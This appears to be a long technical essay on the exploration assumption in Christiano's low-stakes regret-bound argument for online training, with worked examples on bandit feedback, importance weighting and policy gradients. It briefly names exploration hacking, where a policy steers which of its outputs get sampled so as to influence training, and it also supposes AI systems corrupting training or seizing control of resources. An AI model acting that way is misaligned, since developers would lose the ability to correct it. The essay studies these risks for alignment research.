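# The exploration assumption in regret-bound arguments for online training

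## What does the argument claim?

A regret bound guarantees that a system that learns while it works will do almost as well as some reference over a long run of decisions. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) uses this idea to argue that, for safety, it is roughly enough to keep training an AI system on the decisions it actually makes, provided that no small number of those decisions matters much and people have a good way of scoring them. He argues that the system will make mistakes, but training will correct them and the total harm will stay small.

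The argument assumes that the system tries good actions often enough for online training to strengthen them. This exploration assumption is necessary because online training strengthens actions that the system has tried.

### Policies, rewards and the training loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. The state is the situation the system faces when it acts. In his simplest example, a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the policy is the rule for choosing between them. For a chatbot, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole reply. The chatbot's policy gives every possible reply some probability, and running the model draws one reply from that distribution.

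A reward is a number that scores an action. Lambert's thermostat gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write a rule like that for a good reply to a worried customer, so for such tasks developers train a second model on people's judgements of which replies are better and use its output as the reward.

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating data and training on it. The developers take a batch of prompts and have the current policy generate several replies to each. They score the replies and adjust the policy's parameters so that replies with good scores become more likely and those with bad scores less likely. They then repeat the process with the adjusted policy.

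"Good" here usually means better than the alternatives. In one variant that Lambert describes, the algorithm takes each reply's score and subtracts the average score of the other replies to the same prompt. If four replies score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the best gets +0.4, the worst gets −0.4, and the middle two get zero. The update therefore makes the best reply more likely and the worst less likely, while the middle two contribute nothing to it. A fifth reply that would have scored 1.0 also contributes nothing if the policy didn't generate it.

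Supervised learning differs on this point because its data are fixed. Chatbot developers normally begin with a supervised stage called instruction tuning, in which they show the model prompts paired with good replies and make it more likely to produce those replies. This works even if the model would never have come up with the replies by itself, because someone has already put them in the data set. In the reinforcement learning loop, the policy generates the data, so the data change whenever the policy changes. Researchers call this on-policy sampling.

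### Regret

Online learning theory studies systems that learn while making a sequence of decisions. As Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi explains in the foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), the more traditional statistical theory separates training from testing and assumes that all the data come from one fixed distribution. Online learning interleaves training and testing and drops that assumption, so the inputs may drift, or an adversary may pick them.

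Without a fixed distribution of inputs, there is no absolute standard for a good result, because a hard run of inputs would make any system look bad. Theorists therefore measure the system against a comparator, a reference policy that faces the same inputs. Regret is the total by which the system falls short of the comparator. The usual comparator, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), is the best fixed action in hindsight.

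For example, suppose an assistant handles ten requests, and for each one it can either answer immediately or ask a clarifying question first. After each request, its operator works out whether each choice would have earned a point. The assistant picks the choice with the higher total so far, and answers immediately if the totals are tied.

| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
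|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for answering at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Points for asking first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| The assistant's choice | answer | answer | answer | ask | answer | ask | ask | ask | ask | ask | |
| The assistant's points | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

In hindsight, the best fixed choice was to ask first every time, which would have earned 7 points. The assistant earned 5, so its regret is 2, or 0.2 per request. Regret counts only the difference between the assistant's five failures and the three it would have had by always asking. A regret figure means little without a named comparator, since the assistant's regret is minus 2 against the other fixed choice, always answering at once.

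From the sixth request on, the assistant always asks. If asking keeps its lead for another ninety requests, total regret after a hundred will still be 2, or 0.02 per request. Theorists look for this pattern, in which total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round shrinks towards zero.

Regret bounds sometimes hold even when an adversary chooses the data. Orabona analyses a game in which an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1 in each round, the player tries to guess it, and the player's loss is the square of the error. A player who always guesses the average of the earlier numbers has a regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, whatever numbers the adversary picks. This bound is about 32 after a thousand rounds and 59 after a million.

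### The low-stakes setting

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care "very little about any small number of decisions". They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A program that sorts a company's post into folders could plausibly qualify, since a bad afternoon of sorting does little harm, but a program with authority to launch missiles could not.

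The condition requires more than dull work. Christiano specifies that the world's AI systems, taken together, must be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize control of resources from humans. They may try, but people must have time to keep collecting data and fine-tuning, so that the systems' behaviour changes before anything irreversible happens. An AI system that sorts post would not meet the condition if it could rewrite its own training data overnight, even if the letters were trivial.

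In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano described the kind of failure that the condition excludes. A system works well on everything its developers observe, but in one of every quadrillion decisions it tries to kill all humans. This would barely affect an average over its decisions, and the training data would probably contain no instance of it. Good average behaviour is reassuring only if no single decision can do that much damage. But Christiano told Filan that deployed systems will almost certainly be able to fail too fast for an average-case guarantee to cover the harm.

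Christiano assumes low stakes so that he can work on one part of the alignment problem at a time. Researchers often divide the problem into outer alignment, finding an objective that captures what humans want, and inner alignment, making sure the trained system robustly pursues that objective, even in new situations. He finds these terms useful for intuition but too vague to define research problems, and he uses the low-stakes setting as a more precise replacement for outer alignment. If mistakes do little harm and retraining is quick, developers don't have to guarantee in advance that the system will behave well in every strange situation, and the remaining problem is mostly to find a good objective. He calls the other half of the alignment problem handling catastrophes, and admits that he doesn't quite know how to formulate it.

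He also likes that the assumption is about the environment, not the algorithm. One could instead assume that the trained system will internalise whatever objective its developers train it on. In the interview with Filan, he compared that to using a "magical ingredient", because researchers who build on such an assumption will tend to push most of the difficulty into the step they have assumed away. An assumption about the world, such as that nobody can mess things up very fast, leaves less room for this.

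This is a good reason, and it also gives us a standard for judging the argument. If the argument needs a further assumption about how the trained system behaves, then some of the difficulty returns in the way Christiano wanted to prevent.

### The claim

A common worry about trained systems is distributional shift, where the inputs a system receives in use come to differ from those it was trained on. Christiano's main claim is that developers need not worry about this in the low-stakes setting. When the inputs change, the system "may behave poorly for a while", but the developers train it on the new inputs and it adapts. The total harm during this period is small because each bad decision does little harm.

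Suppose a system drafts replies to tax questions, and a change in the law makes its replies wrong. If it sends a thousand replies before its operators retrain it on the new cases, and no single reply can cost anyone more than £10, the change can do at most £10,000 of damage before the first correction. One round of retraining may not fix everything, but if later rounds keep reducing the errors, the total damage stays small compared with the value of the millions of replies the system will go on to send. In Christiano's formal version, the total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions.

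Christiano claims that a system under continued training ends up little worse than an aligned model of similar ability would have been. Regret is the amount by which the system falls short of that model. The claim is weaker than "the system does no harm", because an aligned model can also give a bad answer when a question is beyond it, and harm of that kind doesn't count as regret.

Christiano extends the textbook notion of regret in one respect. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* points out that in the classical model, an action affects the current round's payoff but not later rounds. An AI system's decisions do have later effects, since a rude email today changes what arrives in the inbox tomorrow. Christiano therefore counts an output's later effects as part of its utility.

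A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change to infrastructure or government has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. The setting is low-stakes because no single step matters much. But if humans can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which anyone recognises as bad. He described a similar default picture of AI catastrophe to Filan, comparing humanity to a very rich person whose orders to subordinates somehow never produce results, and who can't work out whom to hold responsible.

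Retraining doesn't help in such a world if the reward is wrong, because retraining only corrects what scores badly, and here the harmful steps score well enough. Christiano accepts this, which is why he thinks the main difficulty is constructing a good objective and treats the training part of the argument as more tractable. A later review posted under *low stakes alignment* goes further, arguing that existing techniques are already good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved, and that outer alignment is therefore mostly solved.

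But even a good objective can correct only the behavior that is scored. The assistant in the table learned to ask first because its operator worked out, after every request, what both choices would have earned. Cesa-Bianchi calls this full feedback. He contrasts it with bandit feedback, which scores only the action taken, and with selective feedback, which is available only after some actions. A spam filter, for example, receives selective feedback when users can correct it only on the emails that reach their inbox. The reinforcement learning loop receives bandit feedback, since it scores only the replies that the policy generated.

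When the ten requests are rerun on those terms, the assistant answers the first one immediately and earns a point. Answering immediately now has one point and asking has none, and asking never earns any because the assistant never asks. It answers all ten requests immediately and finishes with 3 points and a regret of 4. If the same pattern of requests repeats, it will lose another 4 points in every ten requests for as long as it runs, because updating the totals never changes its choices. This happens even though every score it received was correct and no single request mattered much.

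Christiano's formal definition assumes, in a parenthesis, that the AI "sometimes behaves randomly for exploration". He needs the randomness so that the utility of each possible output is well defined, and he doesn't discuss how much of it training would require or where it would come from. In on-policy training, the samples come from the policy itself, and a sufficiently capable policy might choose what to try based on how it expects training to respond, which is known as exploration hacking. Retraining can correct a system only through sampled outputs, so a policy that influences which outputs are sampled also influences what retraining can correct.

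## How is the bound derived?

To derive the bound, Christiano first shows that the total shortfall of an imperfect system equals a sum of shortfalls from single decisions. He then applies a standard theorem about gradient descent to that sum. The first step holds for any system, whether or not it learns. The second step is a proof only for a class of systems that excludes neural networks. For neural networks, he gives heuristic reasons to expect a similar result.

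### The value of one output

The system receives a sequence of T inputs and produces one output for each. Christiano writes `y[t]` for the output at step t, and `U[t](y)` for the total utility people should expect if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves in an aligned way at every later step.

Suppose an assistant that handles a shop's correspondence sends a supplier a rude email. The value of that output depends on what would happen if an aligned assistant took over from the next message. The aligned assistant would apologise, so the only loss from the rude email is the damage that remains after a good apology. Transferring the shop's savings to a thief would cause a far greater loss, because even an aligned assistant couldn't get the money back.

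The stake per decision, ρ, is the largest difference between `U[t](y)` and `U[t](y′)` for any two outputs y and y′. The latency, k, measures the delay, in decisions, before feedback reaches the system through training. Developers can finish training on all the data up to step t before the system has to make decision t + k. If k is 1, they update the system after every decision.

Christiano aims for a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved. The O means "at most some constant times this", where the constant doesn't grow with T. The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. For the tax assistant, ρk is the £10,000 of possible damage before the first correction.

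A regret bound of ρT holds even if the system never learns, because each of the T decisions adds at most ρ to the regret. The target bound grows as √T, much more slowly than T, so the system has to improve over time to reach it.

### Adding up the decisions

Christiano splits the total shortfall into separate parts for separate decisions by imagining an aligned model that takes over at different points. It isn't obvious that the shortfall can be split this way, because an early mistake can change every later input.

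Let V(n) be the expected total utility if the actual system makes the first n decisions and the aligned model M* makes the rest. Then V(0) is the expected utility if M* makes every decision, and V(T) is the expected utility if the actual system makes all T decisions. Regret is V(0) − V(T).

Now take a single step t, when the actual system has already made t − 1 decisions. If M* chooses the output at this step, and decisions are aligned afterwards, the expected total is V(t − 1). If the actual system chooses the output and M* takes over from the next step, the total is V(t). With `y*[t]` for the output that M* would have chosen, the cost of letting the actual system make this one decision is

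`U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) = V(t − 1) − V(t)`

When these differences are added over all the steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only V(0) − V(T) remains. This is called a telescoping sum. With three decisions, for example, the sum is (V(0) − V(1)) + (V(1) − V(2)) + (V(2) − V(3)), which equals V(0) − V(3).

| Who makes the decisions | Expected total value | Cost of the latest handover |
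|---|---|---|
| M* makes all three | £100 | |
| The system makes the first, M* the other two | £96 | £4 |
| The system makes the first two, M* the third | £95 | £1 |
| The system makes all three | £92 | £3 |

The three costs add up to £8, which is also the difference between £100 and £92.

Christiano's post contains a small sign error. It defines the overall regret as the actual utility minus the aligned utility, which is negative when the system does worse, but then sums the differences with the opposite sign. The sum follows the usual convention, in which a shortfall counts as positive regret.

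One step's value equals the next on average, not in every run. For example, the supplier might go bankrupt between two emails for reasons unrelated to either, and the expected total would drop even though the assistant did nothing wrong. Such luck cancels out in expectation, so the result concerns expected regret.

The telescoping step also accounts for the later effects that textbook regret leaves out, and it counts each of them exactly once. Each term compares two outputs in the situation the actual system has reached, including their effects on the future. If the assistant fails to apologise for its rude email, the extra damage counts against the decision not to apologise.

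The argument so far applies to any system, including one that never improves. To bound the sum by something smaller than ρT, Christiano supposes that the developers have a perfect objective and can compute the utilities `U[t](y)` exactly, so they can train the system to choose outputs with high utility. He admits that nobody can compute these utilities exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that people learn only years later. He therefore expects to settle for the weaker claim that the system does as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, rather than on every possible sequence of events.

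### Gradient descent on convex losses

A trained policy's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let `θ[t]` be the parameters at step t and θ* the parameters that would produce M*. The loss `ℓ[t](θ)` is the negative of the expected utility at step t when a policy with parameters θ draws the output. Regret is then the total loss of the sequence of trained policies minus the total loss of M* on the same steps.

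The gradient `g[t]` is the direction in which the loss at `θ[t]` rises fastest, and its length measures how steep the loss is there. Gradient descent takes a step in the opposite direction:

`θ[t+1] = θ[t] − η g[t]`

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. If the step leads outside the permitted range of parameters, the algorithm moves to the nearest permitted point.

Orabona proves a regret bound for this algorithm in a few lines. The proof requires the losses to be convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. A bowl is convex, while a landscape with two valleys isn't. If a loss is convex, a straight line that touches the graph at `θ[t]` never rises above it anywhere else, and this gives

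`ℓ[t](θ[t]) − ℓ[t](θ*) ≤ g[t] · (θ[t] − θ*)`

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The inequality means that if the current policy does worse than M*, the downhill direction must point at least partly towards θ*. A small enough step in that direction will therefore bring the policy closer to M*.

To see how much closer, expand the squared distance after the step:

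`‖θ[t+1] − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ[t] − θ*‖² − 2η g[t] · (θ[t] − θ*) + η²‖g[t]‖²`

Moving to the nearest permitted point can only shorten the distance, which is why this is an inequality. Rearranging it and combining it with the previous line gives a bound on the regret of one step:

`ℓ[t](θ[t]) − ℓ[t](θ*) ≤ (‖θ[t] − θ*‖² − ‖θ[t+1] − θ*‖²)/(2η) + (η/2)‖g[t]‖²`

Adding this up over T steps produces a second telescoping sum, because the distance at the end of one step is the distance at the start of the next. Let D be the largest distance between any two permitted settings of the parameters, and let G be the largest length of any gradient. Then

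`regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2`

The first term reflects a limit on how far the policy can move toward M*. Each time the policy does worse than M*, it moves closer to M*, apart from a small correction. The distance between them starts at no more than D and can't fall below zero, so the policy can't keep doing much worse than M*. The corrections add up to the second term. According to Orabona, they arise because the learner has to choose before the loss is revealed.

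A small learning rate η makes the first term large because the policy learns slowly, and a large η makes the second term large because the policy overshoots. The terms are equal when η is D/(G√T), which gives a bound of DG√T. If D and G are both 1 and T is 10,000, η is 0.01, each term is 50, and the regret is at most 100, or 0.01 per step. Orabona also proves that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for convex losses in general.

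Small steps matter even with full feedback. The assistant that chose between answering and asking always picked the option with the best record so far, a rule Orabona calls Follow-the-Leader. He gives an example in which this rule fails badly. In each round, a player picks a number between −1 and 1, and the loss is that number times a slope. The slope is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. The best choice on past rounds flips between 1 and −1, and it is always the worst choice for the next round. After 10,000 rounds, Follow-the-Leader has a total loss of about 10,000, while always picking 0 would give a loss of 0. Gradient descent that starts at 0 with the learning rate above hardly moves and loses about 100.

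The guarantee holds for every sequence of convex losses with bounded gradients, including one that an adversary chooses in response to the learner's moves. Christiano needs this because his losses depend on the system's earlier outputs, so they don't come from a fixed distribution.

### The comparator and the gradient

The proof also relies on M* staying fixed, because the distances cancel only if both are measured from the same θ*. But Christiano's M* is an aligned model about as capable as the current system, so it should improve as the system does.

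If θ* moves, each move leaves an extra term in the sum. If θ* travels a total distance P, the same proof gives a regret of at most G√(T(D² + 2DP)) with the best choice of η. For a million steps, with D and G at 1, the bound is 1,000 if θ* doesn't move and about 4,600 if it travels a distance of 10. If it moves by a hundredth at every step, the bound is about 14% of T, and this share doesn't shrink however long the system runs.

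Christiano isn't worried about this because he thinks similar methods can produce bounds against the best fixed way of transforming each current model into an aligned one, which lets the aligned model change during training. He would also accept a bound against the most competent aligned model at the end of training, though he expects that to be somewhat harder. This comparison is more demanding because early models would incur regret for lacking abilities they hadn't yet been trained to have.

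The developers also don't have the exact gradient, because it depends on the utility of every output the system might have produced, and there are too many to score. Christiano therefore uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which replaces the gradient with an estimate from sampled outputs. The estimate must be unbiased, meaning its average over many draws equals the true gradient. Because the parameters `θ[t]` are fixed before the outputs are sampled, random errors in the estimate cancel out of the expected regret. A consistent error wouldn't cancel and would add to the bound at every step, as a flawed reward also can.

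Random errors still affect the second term, where G² now has to bound the average squared length of the estimates. An estimate can be right on average and still be useless if it is almost always zero and rarely enormous, because G would then be so large that DG√T exceeds the greatest possible loss.

Poor gradient information can make a regret bound much weaker. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2008), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, studied a learner with bandit feedback, which has to estimate the gradient from the loss at a single random point. The estimate is slightly biased. They proved that regret over n rounds still grows more slowly than n, but their bound is of order n^(5/6), compared with √n under full feedback. With constants set to 1, the bound after a million rounds is 100,000 instead of 1,000.

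Developers of a language model have an advantage over this learner because they know the probability the policy gave each output it produced. They can use that probability to build an unbiased estimate, but they still have to keep the estimate's size under control.

### From √T to ρk√T

The stake per decision, ρ, enters the bound through G. If no choice of output can change the total utility by more than ρ, then a small change in the output probabilities can change the expected utility by only a small fraction of ρ. The gradient bound G is therefore proportional to ρ, and DG√T becomes a constant times ρ√T. This constant, which the O notation omits, includes D, the distance training may have to cover. Nobody knows how big the constant is for a large neural network.

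Christiano works through only the case k = 1 and says he thinks longer delays are basically the same. Research on delayed feedback supports him, and the known rates are better than the one he asks for. Orabona shows that a constant delay of k gives regret of order √(kT), though his count of the delay differs by one. A cruder version of his analysis would give k√T, the form of Christiano's target.

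A simple method also reaches the better rate: k separate learners could take turns making decisions. If k = 100, the first learner handles decisions 1, 101, 201 and so on. Each learner gets its feedback before its next turn and makes T/k decisions, so its regret is at most DG√(T/k). The total regret of the k learners is therefore at most DG√(kT).

In the worst case, delay must increase regret by at least this much. *Parallel Online Learning* (2011) describes an adversary that presents each new problem k times in a row, where k is the length of the delay. The learner has to answer every copy before it gets feedback on the first, so it learns at 1/k of the normal speed. The same paper finds that without an adversary, delay adds a large fixed amount of regret at the start and then makes hardly any difference. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) reaches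 the same conclusion for a wide range of problems, showing that delay multiplies regret when an adversary picks the data but only adds to it when the data come from a fixed distribution.

The more recent *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) handles delays that vary from round to round. It splits regret into a learning term that is independent of the delay and a drift term caused by the delay. In its bound for bandit feedback, the delay adds a term of order √(kT) if every delay is k.

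With every constant set to 1 and k = 100, the two rates differ as follows. The loss cannot exceed T, so a bound of 100% of T or more is uninformative.

| Decisions (T) | Christiano's target, k√T | As a share of T | Sharper rate, √(kT) | As a share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | over 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1% |
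| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Christiano's target rules nothing out until the system has made more than 10,000 decisions, and after a million it still allows 10% of the greatest possible loss. In general, the target becomes informative once T exceeds k², and the sharper rate once T exceeds k.

Suppose a widely used service makes a million decisions a week and its developers retrain it weekly. Under Christiano's formula, the bound would become informative after a million weeks, or about 19,000 years. Under the sharper formula, it would fall to 10% of the greatest possible loss after a hundred weeks. These figures assume that the unknown constants equal 1, so they aren't forecasts, but they show that the argument's practical value depends heavily on quick retraining and on the better rate.

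### What about neural networks?

The losses would be convex if the policy were a table with a probability for every output to every prompt. Expected utility is the average of the outputs' utilities weighted by these probabilities, so it is linear in them. But a table has separate entries for each prompt, so training on one prompt doesn't change the policy on any other, and D grows with the number of prompts. If nearly every prompt is new, D√T grows as fast as T, and the bound no longer guarantees that average regret shrinks toward zero.

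A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, which lets it generalise, but its output probabilities then depend on the parameters in a complicated way, and the losses are no longer convex. The downhill direction may therefore lead away from M*. Suppose the loss has two valleys, one with its lowest point at 0.5 and the other at 0. If training starts in the higher valley and takes small steps, it settles at the bottom of that valley and stays there. The policy then loses 0.5 more than M* at every step, so its regret after T steps is about 0.5T. The gradients are small and accurate and the comparator never moves, so this regret is due only to the lack of convexity.

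Christiano accepts that he can't prove a bound for neural networks, but calls this a "hiccough" and gives three reasons for expecting something similar to hold. He points out that if SGD can't find the best parameters, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. M* shares such weaknesses, so they don't add to regret. This argument is convincing for failures that make every model somewhat less capable. It doesn't cover a training process that finds unaligned models more easily than aligned ones, since that would hurt only the aligned models.

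He also suggests that the proper comparison is with the "best learnable model", and says that the argument for such a bound is heuristic but seems valid. However, it is hard to decide what counts as learnable. If it means "whatever SGD reaches from its starting point", the bound is true almost by definition. The policy stuck in the higher valley has almost no regret, because the lower valley wasn't learnable from where it began. The bound is useful for safety only if M* is among the learnable models.

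His third reason addresses this. He argues that any satisfactory alignment scheme must already explain why the aligned model M* isn't much harder to find than the unaligned model M. That explanation is basically what one needs to argue that SGD has a regret bound relative to M*. If he's right, the regret argument adds little to the work that alignment researchers have to do anyway.

I think this is his best reply, but it leaves a gap. Even if SGD can find M* from a fresh start with suitable data, it may not find M* from the current policy by training on that policy's own outputs. In the two-valley example, SGD misses the lower valley but would have found it if it had started on the other side of the ridge.

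In 2021, Christiano said he would revise his view if experiments showed that online bounds were a problem. All the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, though he didn't describe them. He wanted to leave the technical questions until researchers had solved the harder conceptual ones.

The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats convergence as more of an open problem. In its 2025 research agenda, the team notes that we know from learning theory when training will come close to the optimum, but "only if everything is convex". The remark is about debate, a training method in which AI systems argue and the reward is meant to favour honest answers. The team's guarantees describe the equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy. The team therefore needs a reason to believe that a system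 that has stopped changing in training has reached that equilibrium.

This requirement differs from Christiano's, since he needs only to keep up with M*, not to find the equilibrium of a game. But both depend on whether training that has stopped making progress has really run out of better options. The team hopes that theories closer to real neural networks, such as singular learning theory, will help answer this. It agrees with Christiano that online training can reduce the harm from distributional shift, but adds that this isn't a complete solution when a single bad output could be dangerous.

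### The premises

The derivation uses nine premises. The first two describe the low-stakes setting, and the others concern the reward, the training process and the comparator.

1. No single output can change the total utility by more than ρ, and ρ is small compared with everything at stake.
2. Developers keep training the system for as long as it runs, and feedback on each decision reaches it within k decisions, where k is small compared with T.
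3. They train it on the situations it actually meets, or on a fair sample of them.
4. They can score an output by its utility `U[t](y)`, or by a reward that is close enough. For this utility to be well defined, Christiano has the system sometimes behave randomly.
5. The gradient estimates are unbiased, so they equal the true gradient on average.
6. The average squared size of these estimates is at most G², and G is small enough for the bound to be useful.
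7. Some setting of the parameters produces M*, and it isn't too far from where training starts.
8. M* stays fixed, changes slowly, or follows from the current model by a fixed transformation.
9. The losses are convex or, for neural networks, SGD approaches M* about as reliably as if they were.

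## Where does the derivation assume that good actions are tried?

Christiano mentions exploration only once in his derivation, in the parenthesis about the AI sometimes behaving randomly "for exploration". He treats `U[t](y)` as a conditional expectation, the average utility over the cases in which the system faces a given state of the world and outputs y. The randomness gives `U[t](y)` a definite value, because without it the system might never output y in that state, and there would be no cases to average.

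Some randomness is also necessary because an adversary can predict a deterministic learner's next choice and make that choice a bad one. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, points out that for any deterministic learner, some sequence of losses produces a regret of at least half the number of rounds.

But any nonzero probability, even one in 10³⁰⁰, is enough to define `U[t](y)`. Language models meet this condition automatically because they turn their internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never assigns a probability of exactly zero. A system can therefore meet the condition while almost never trying anything new.

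The derivation relies on exploration again when it turns to training, though Christiano doesn't mention it there. Even with a perfect objective, the training he describes scores only outputs the system has sampled from its own distribution. Training therefore depends on how often the system samples good outputs, and the definition sets no lower limit on that.

### Full and bandit feedback

Because developers score only the sampled output, the system gets bandit feedback instead of full feedback. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives medical treatment as a classic example. A doctor sees how well the treatment a patient received worked, but never finds out what another would have done. Doctors have to try treatments to learn about them, so some patients get a worse treatment.

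An exercise in the same textbook suggests that bandit feedback is harder because the learner sees only the score of the action it takes, not because it gets less feedback. In the exercise, the learner sees one score per round but can choose to see the score of an action it didn't take. If each action's scores come from a fixed distribution, it can keep its regret below a limit that doesn't grow with time. When it can see only the score of the action it took, its regret keeps growing. On-policy training also limits the learner to feedback on the actions it takes.

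A learner can keep its regret low even if it sees the scores of all actions in only a small fraction of rounds. The 2012 survey reports that if a learner sees the scores of all K actions in only m of its n rounds, the best achievable regret is of order n√(ln K/m). With two actions and a million rounds, full scores on a random 1% of the rounds would give a regret of about 8,300 if the omitted constant is 1, which is less than 1% of the greatest possible loss.

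Christiano had drawn a similar distinction in an earlier essay, *Online guarantees and AI control*. He considers a system that has to do almost as well as the best member of some class of alternatives. If the system can evaluate alternatives without using them, its regret grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. Prediction works this way, because once the next data point arrives, the system can check how well every predictor would have done. If the system has to use an alternative to evaluate it, it may not notice a good one until it tries it. Its regret is then typically linear in the size of the class, "since we have to try each option". Christiano puts reinforcement learning in general in this second category, though he adds that there are intermediate cases.

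For example, suppose one of 1,000 strategies always earns a point and the others never do. With full feedback, the learner can identify the good strategy after one round. With bandit feedback, a learner that tries the strategies one by one in random order fails about 500 times on average before it finds the good one. With a million strategies, it fails about 500,000 times on average.

The low-stakes argument uses reinforcement learning, so this distinction should affect it. But the target bound, O(ρk√T), has no term for the number of possible outputs or for how often the system tries the good ones.

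In ordinary on-policy training, developers of language models effectively get bandit feedback, as the doctor does, even if their reward model is perfect. They can have it score as many replies to a prompt as their budget allows, including replies that the policy didn't write, but someone or something has to write each reply first. A reply of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Nobody can list them all, so the developers score only the handful that the policy produces.

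### Estimating rewards from samples

Importance weighting is a standard way to imitate full feedback when only the chosen action's reward is visible. Theorists divide that reward by the policy's probability of choosing that action, and they record zero for every other action.

Suppose an action has a true reward of 1 and the policy takes it a quarter of the time. The estimate is 4 in a quarter of the rounds and 0 in the rest, so it averages 1. In general, for an action with reward r and probability p, the average is

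`p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r`

The estimate is therefore unbiased. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that this lets theorists apply a guarantee for full feedback to bandit feedback, though the guarantee becomes weaker by an amount that depends on the estimates' average squared size.

The calculation fails if p is zero, because the policy then never takes the action and the estimate is always 0, even if the true reward is 1. More data won't correct this error. Premise 5 of the derivation, which requires unbiased gradient estimates, is therefore false for any good action that the policy never takes.

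When p is positive but small, the estimate is unbiased but extremely erratic. Its average square is

`p × (r/p)² = r²/p`

and its variance is r²(1/p − 1). With a reward of 1 and a probability of one in a million, the estimate is almost always 0, but about once in a million rounds it is a million. Its average square is also a million. This is a problem for premise 6, which says that the average squared size of the gradient estimates is at most G², and that G is small enough for the bound to be useful.

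A policy that chooses between a good action with reward 1 and a bad action with reward 0 shows the effect on the bound. Its only parameter is p, the probability of the good action. The expected reward is p, so the loss is −p and the true gradient is −1. The importance-weighted estimate of the gradient is −1/p when the policy takes the good action and 0 otherwise, so its root-mean-square size is 1/√p. This is largest at the starting value of p, since p never falls below it, so G is 1/√p at that value. The distance D is at most 1, and the bound DG√T becomes √(T/p), where p is the starting value.

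If p, the probability of taking the good action, starts at one in a million, the bound after a million decisions is a million, which is also the greatest possible loss. The bound becomes informative only when the number of decisions, T, exceeds 1/p, and by then the policy would on average have taken the good action once.

The actual regret is large here, not just the bound. With the derivation's learning rate, D/(G√T), the first sample of the good action would move the policy to p = 1, so all the regret comes from the decisions before that sample. In about 37% of runs, the policy never takes the good action in its million decisions. Averaged over all runs, the regret is about 632,000.

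### A worked example

Real policies usually learn from the same kind of feedback in a different way, so it helps to run the two-action example under several training rules. The good action again has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of one in a million, and the bad action has a reward of 0. The step size is 0.1, and training must raise the good action's probability to one half.

With full feedback, a learner can use exponential weights, an algorithm also known as Hedge. It gives each action a weight and chooses actions in proportion to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by e raised to the step size times the action's reward. The good action's weight grows by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105, per round, while the bad action's weight stays the same. The two weights are equal when the good action's has grown a millionfold, which takes

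`ln(1,000,000)/0.1 = 13.8/0.1 ≈ 138 rounds`

The learner misses about 139 points of reward in total, however long it runs.

A neural network that uses softmax adjusts logits, the raw scores that softmax converts into probabilities. With two actions, one logit z is enough, and the good action's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logit is −13.8 when this probability is one in a million and 0 when it is one half. Exponential weights raise this logit by 0.1 per round.

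A policy gradient method raises the logit in proportion to how much raising it would increase the expected reward. The expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), so each update adds 0.1 × p(1 − p) to the logit. The first update adds about 0.0000001, a millionth of what exponential weights add.

Updates get larger as p rises, but slowly. While p is small, each update increases p by about 0.1p², which lowers 1/p by about 0.1. Since 1/p starts at a million and has to fall to 2, the policy needs about 10 million updates. The first doubling, from one in a million to two in a million, takes half of them.

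The calculation uses the exact expected gradient, so the result doesn't depend on unlucky sampling. It is also consistent with theorems that policy gradients eventually converge, because the policy here does eventually converge.

Premise 9, convexity, fails in this version of the example, where the parameter is a logit. In the derivation, convexity guarantees that the current policy's shortfall is at most the gradient times the distance to the comparator's parameters. Let the comparator have a logit of 13.8, so that it takes the good action all but one time in a million. The shortfall is then almost 1, but the gradient is about 0.000001 and the distance is 27.6, so their product is 0.0000276. The shortfall is about 36,000 times larger than the inequality allows. This failure has the same cause as the one in the version where the parameter was the probability itself, which is that the good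 action is rarely tried. In that version the loss was convex, but the gradient estimates were enormous.

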